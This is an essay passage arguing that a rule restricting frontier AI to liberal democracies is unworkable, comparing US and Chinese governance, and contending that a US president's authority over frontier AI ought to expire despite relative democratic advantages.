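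A rule that only liberal democracies may hold frontier AI would exclude every current holder, including the United States, the only democracy among them. China would ignore the rule. American allies such as the Netherlands and Taiwan could try to enforce it by withholding chipmaking machines and chips, but they rely on the United States for their defence. An American law could order officials to stop using frontier AI if the country's democracy score fell too low, but those officials would work for the president whose conduct had lowered it.

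The usual reply is that relative differences still matter. The United States scores far above China on the Liberal Democracy Index. The Democratic victory in the 2026 midterms, described by the law firm WilmerHale, showed that voters can still defeat the president's party. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an online discussion from 2025, several people defend the United States in this way while criticising its government. One points out that Americans will get a few chances to change direction before AI determines the long-term future, whereas Chinese citizens may get none. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* predicts that China might become less repressive if it controlled the future, but that one or a few party leaders would probably keep most of the power.

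The main difficulty with this reply, raised by a commenter on *China won’t win the AI race but would it be much worse*, is that if controllable superintelligence arrived, whoever was in office could use it to stay there. Presidents, like party leaders, tend to be people who seek power. A country's average record over decades would then matter less than whether its judges, officials and soldiers could still stop the leader at that time.

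The relative argument is good enough for reversible decisions. The Dutch government, for example, can reasonably prefer American buyers to Chinese ones when it decides where chipmaking machines may be sold, and review that choice next year. But being much more democratic than China doesn't make a government safe enough to hold permanent power over everyone else. Someone can consistently want the United States to stay ahead and insist that its president's authority over frontier AI should expire.
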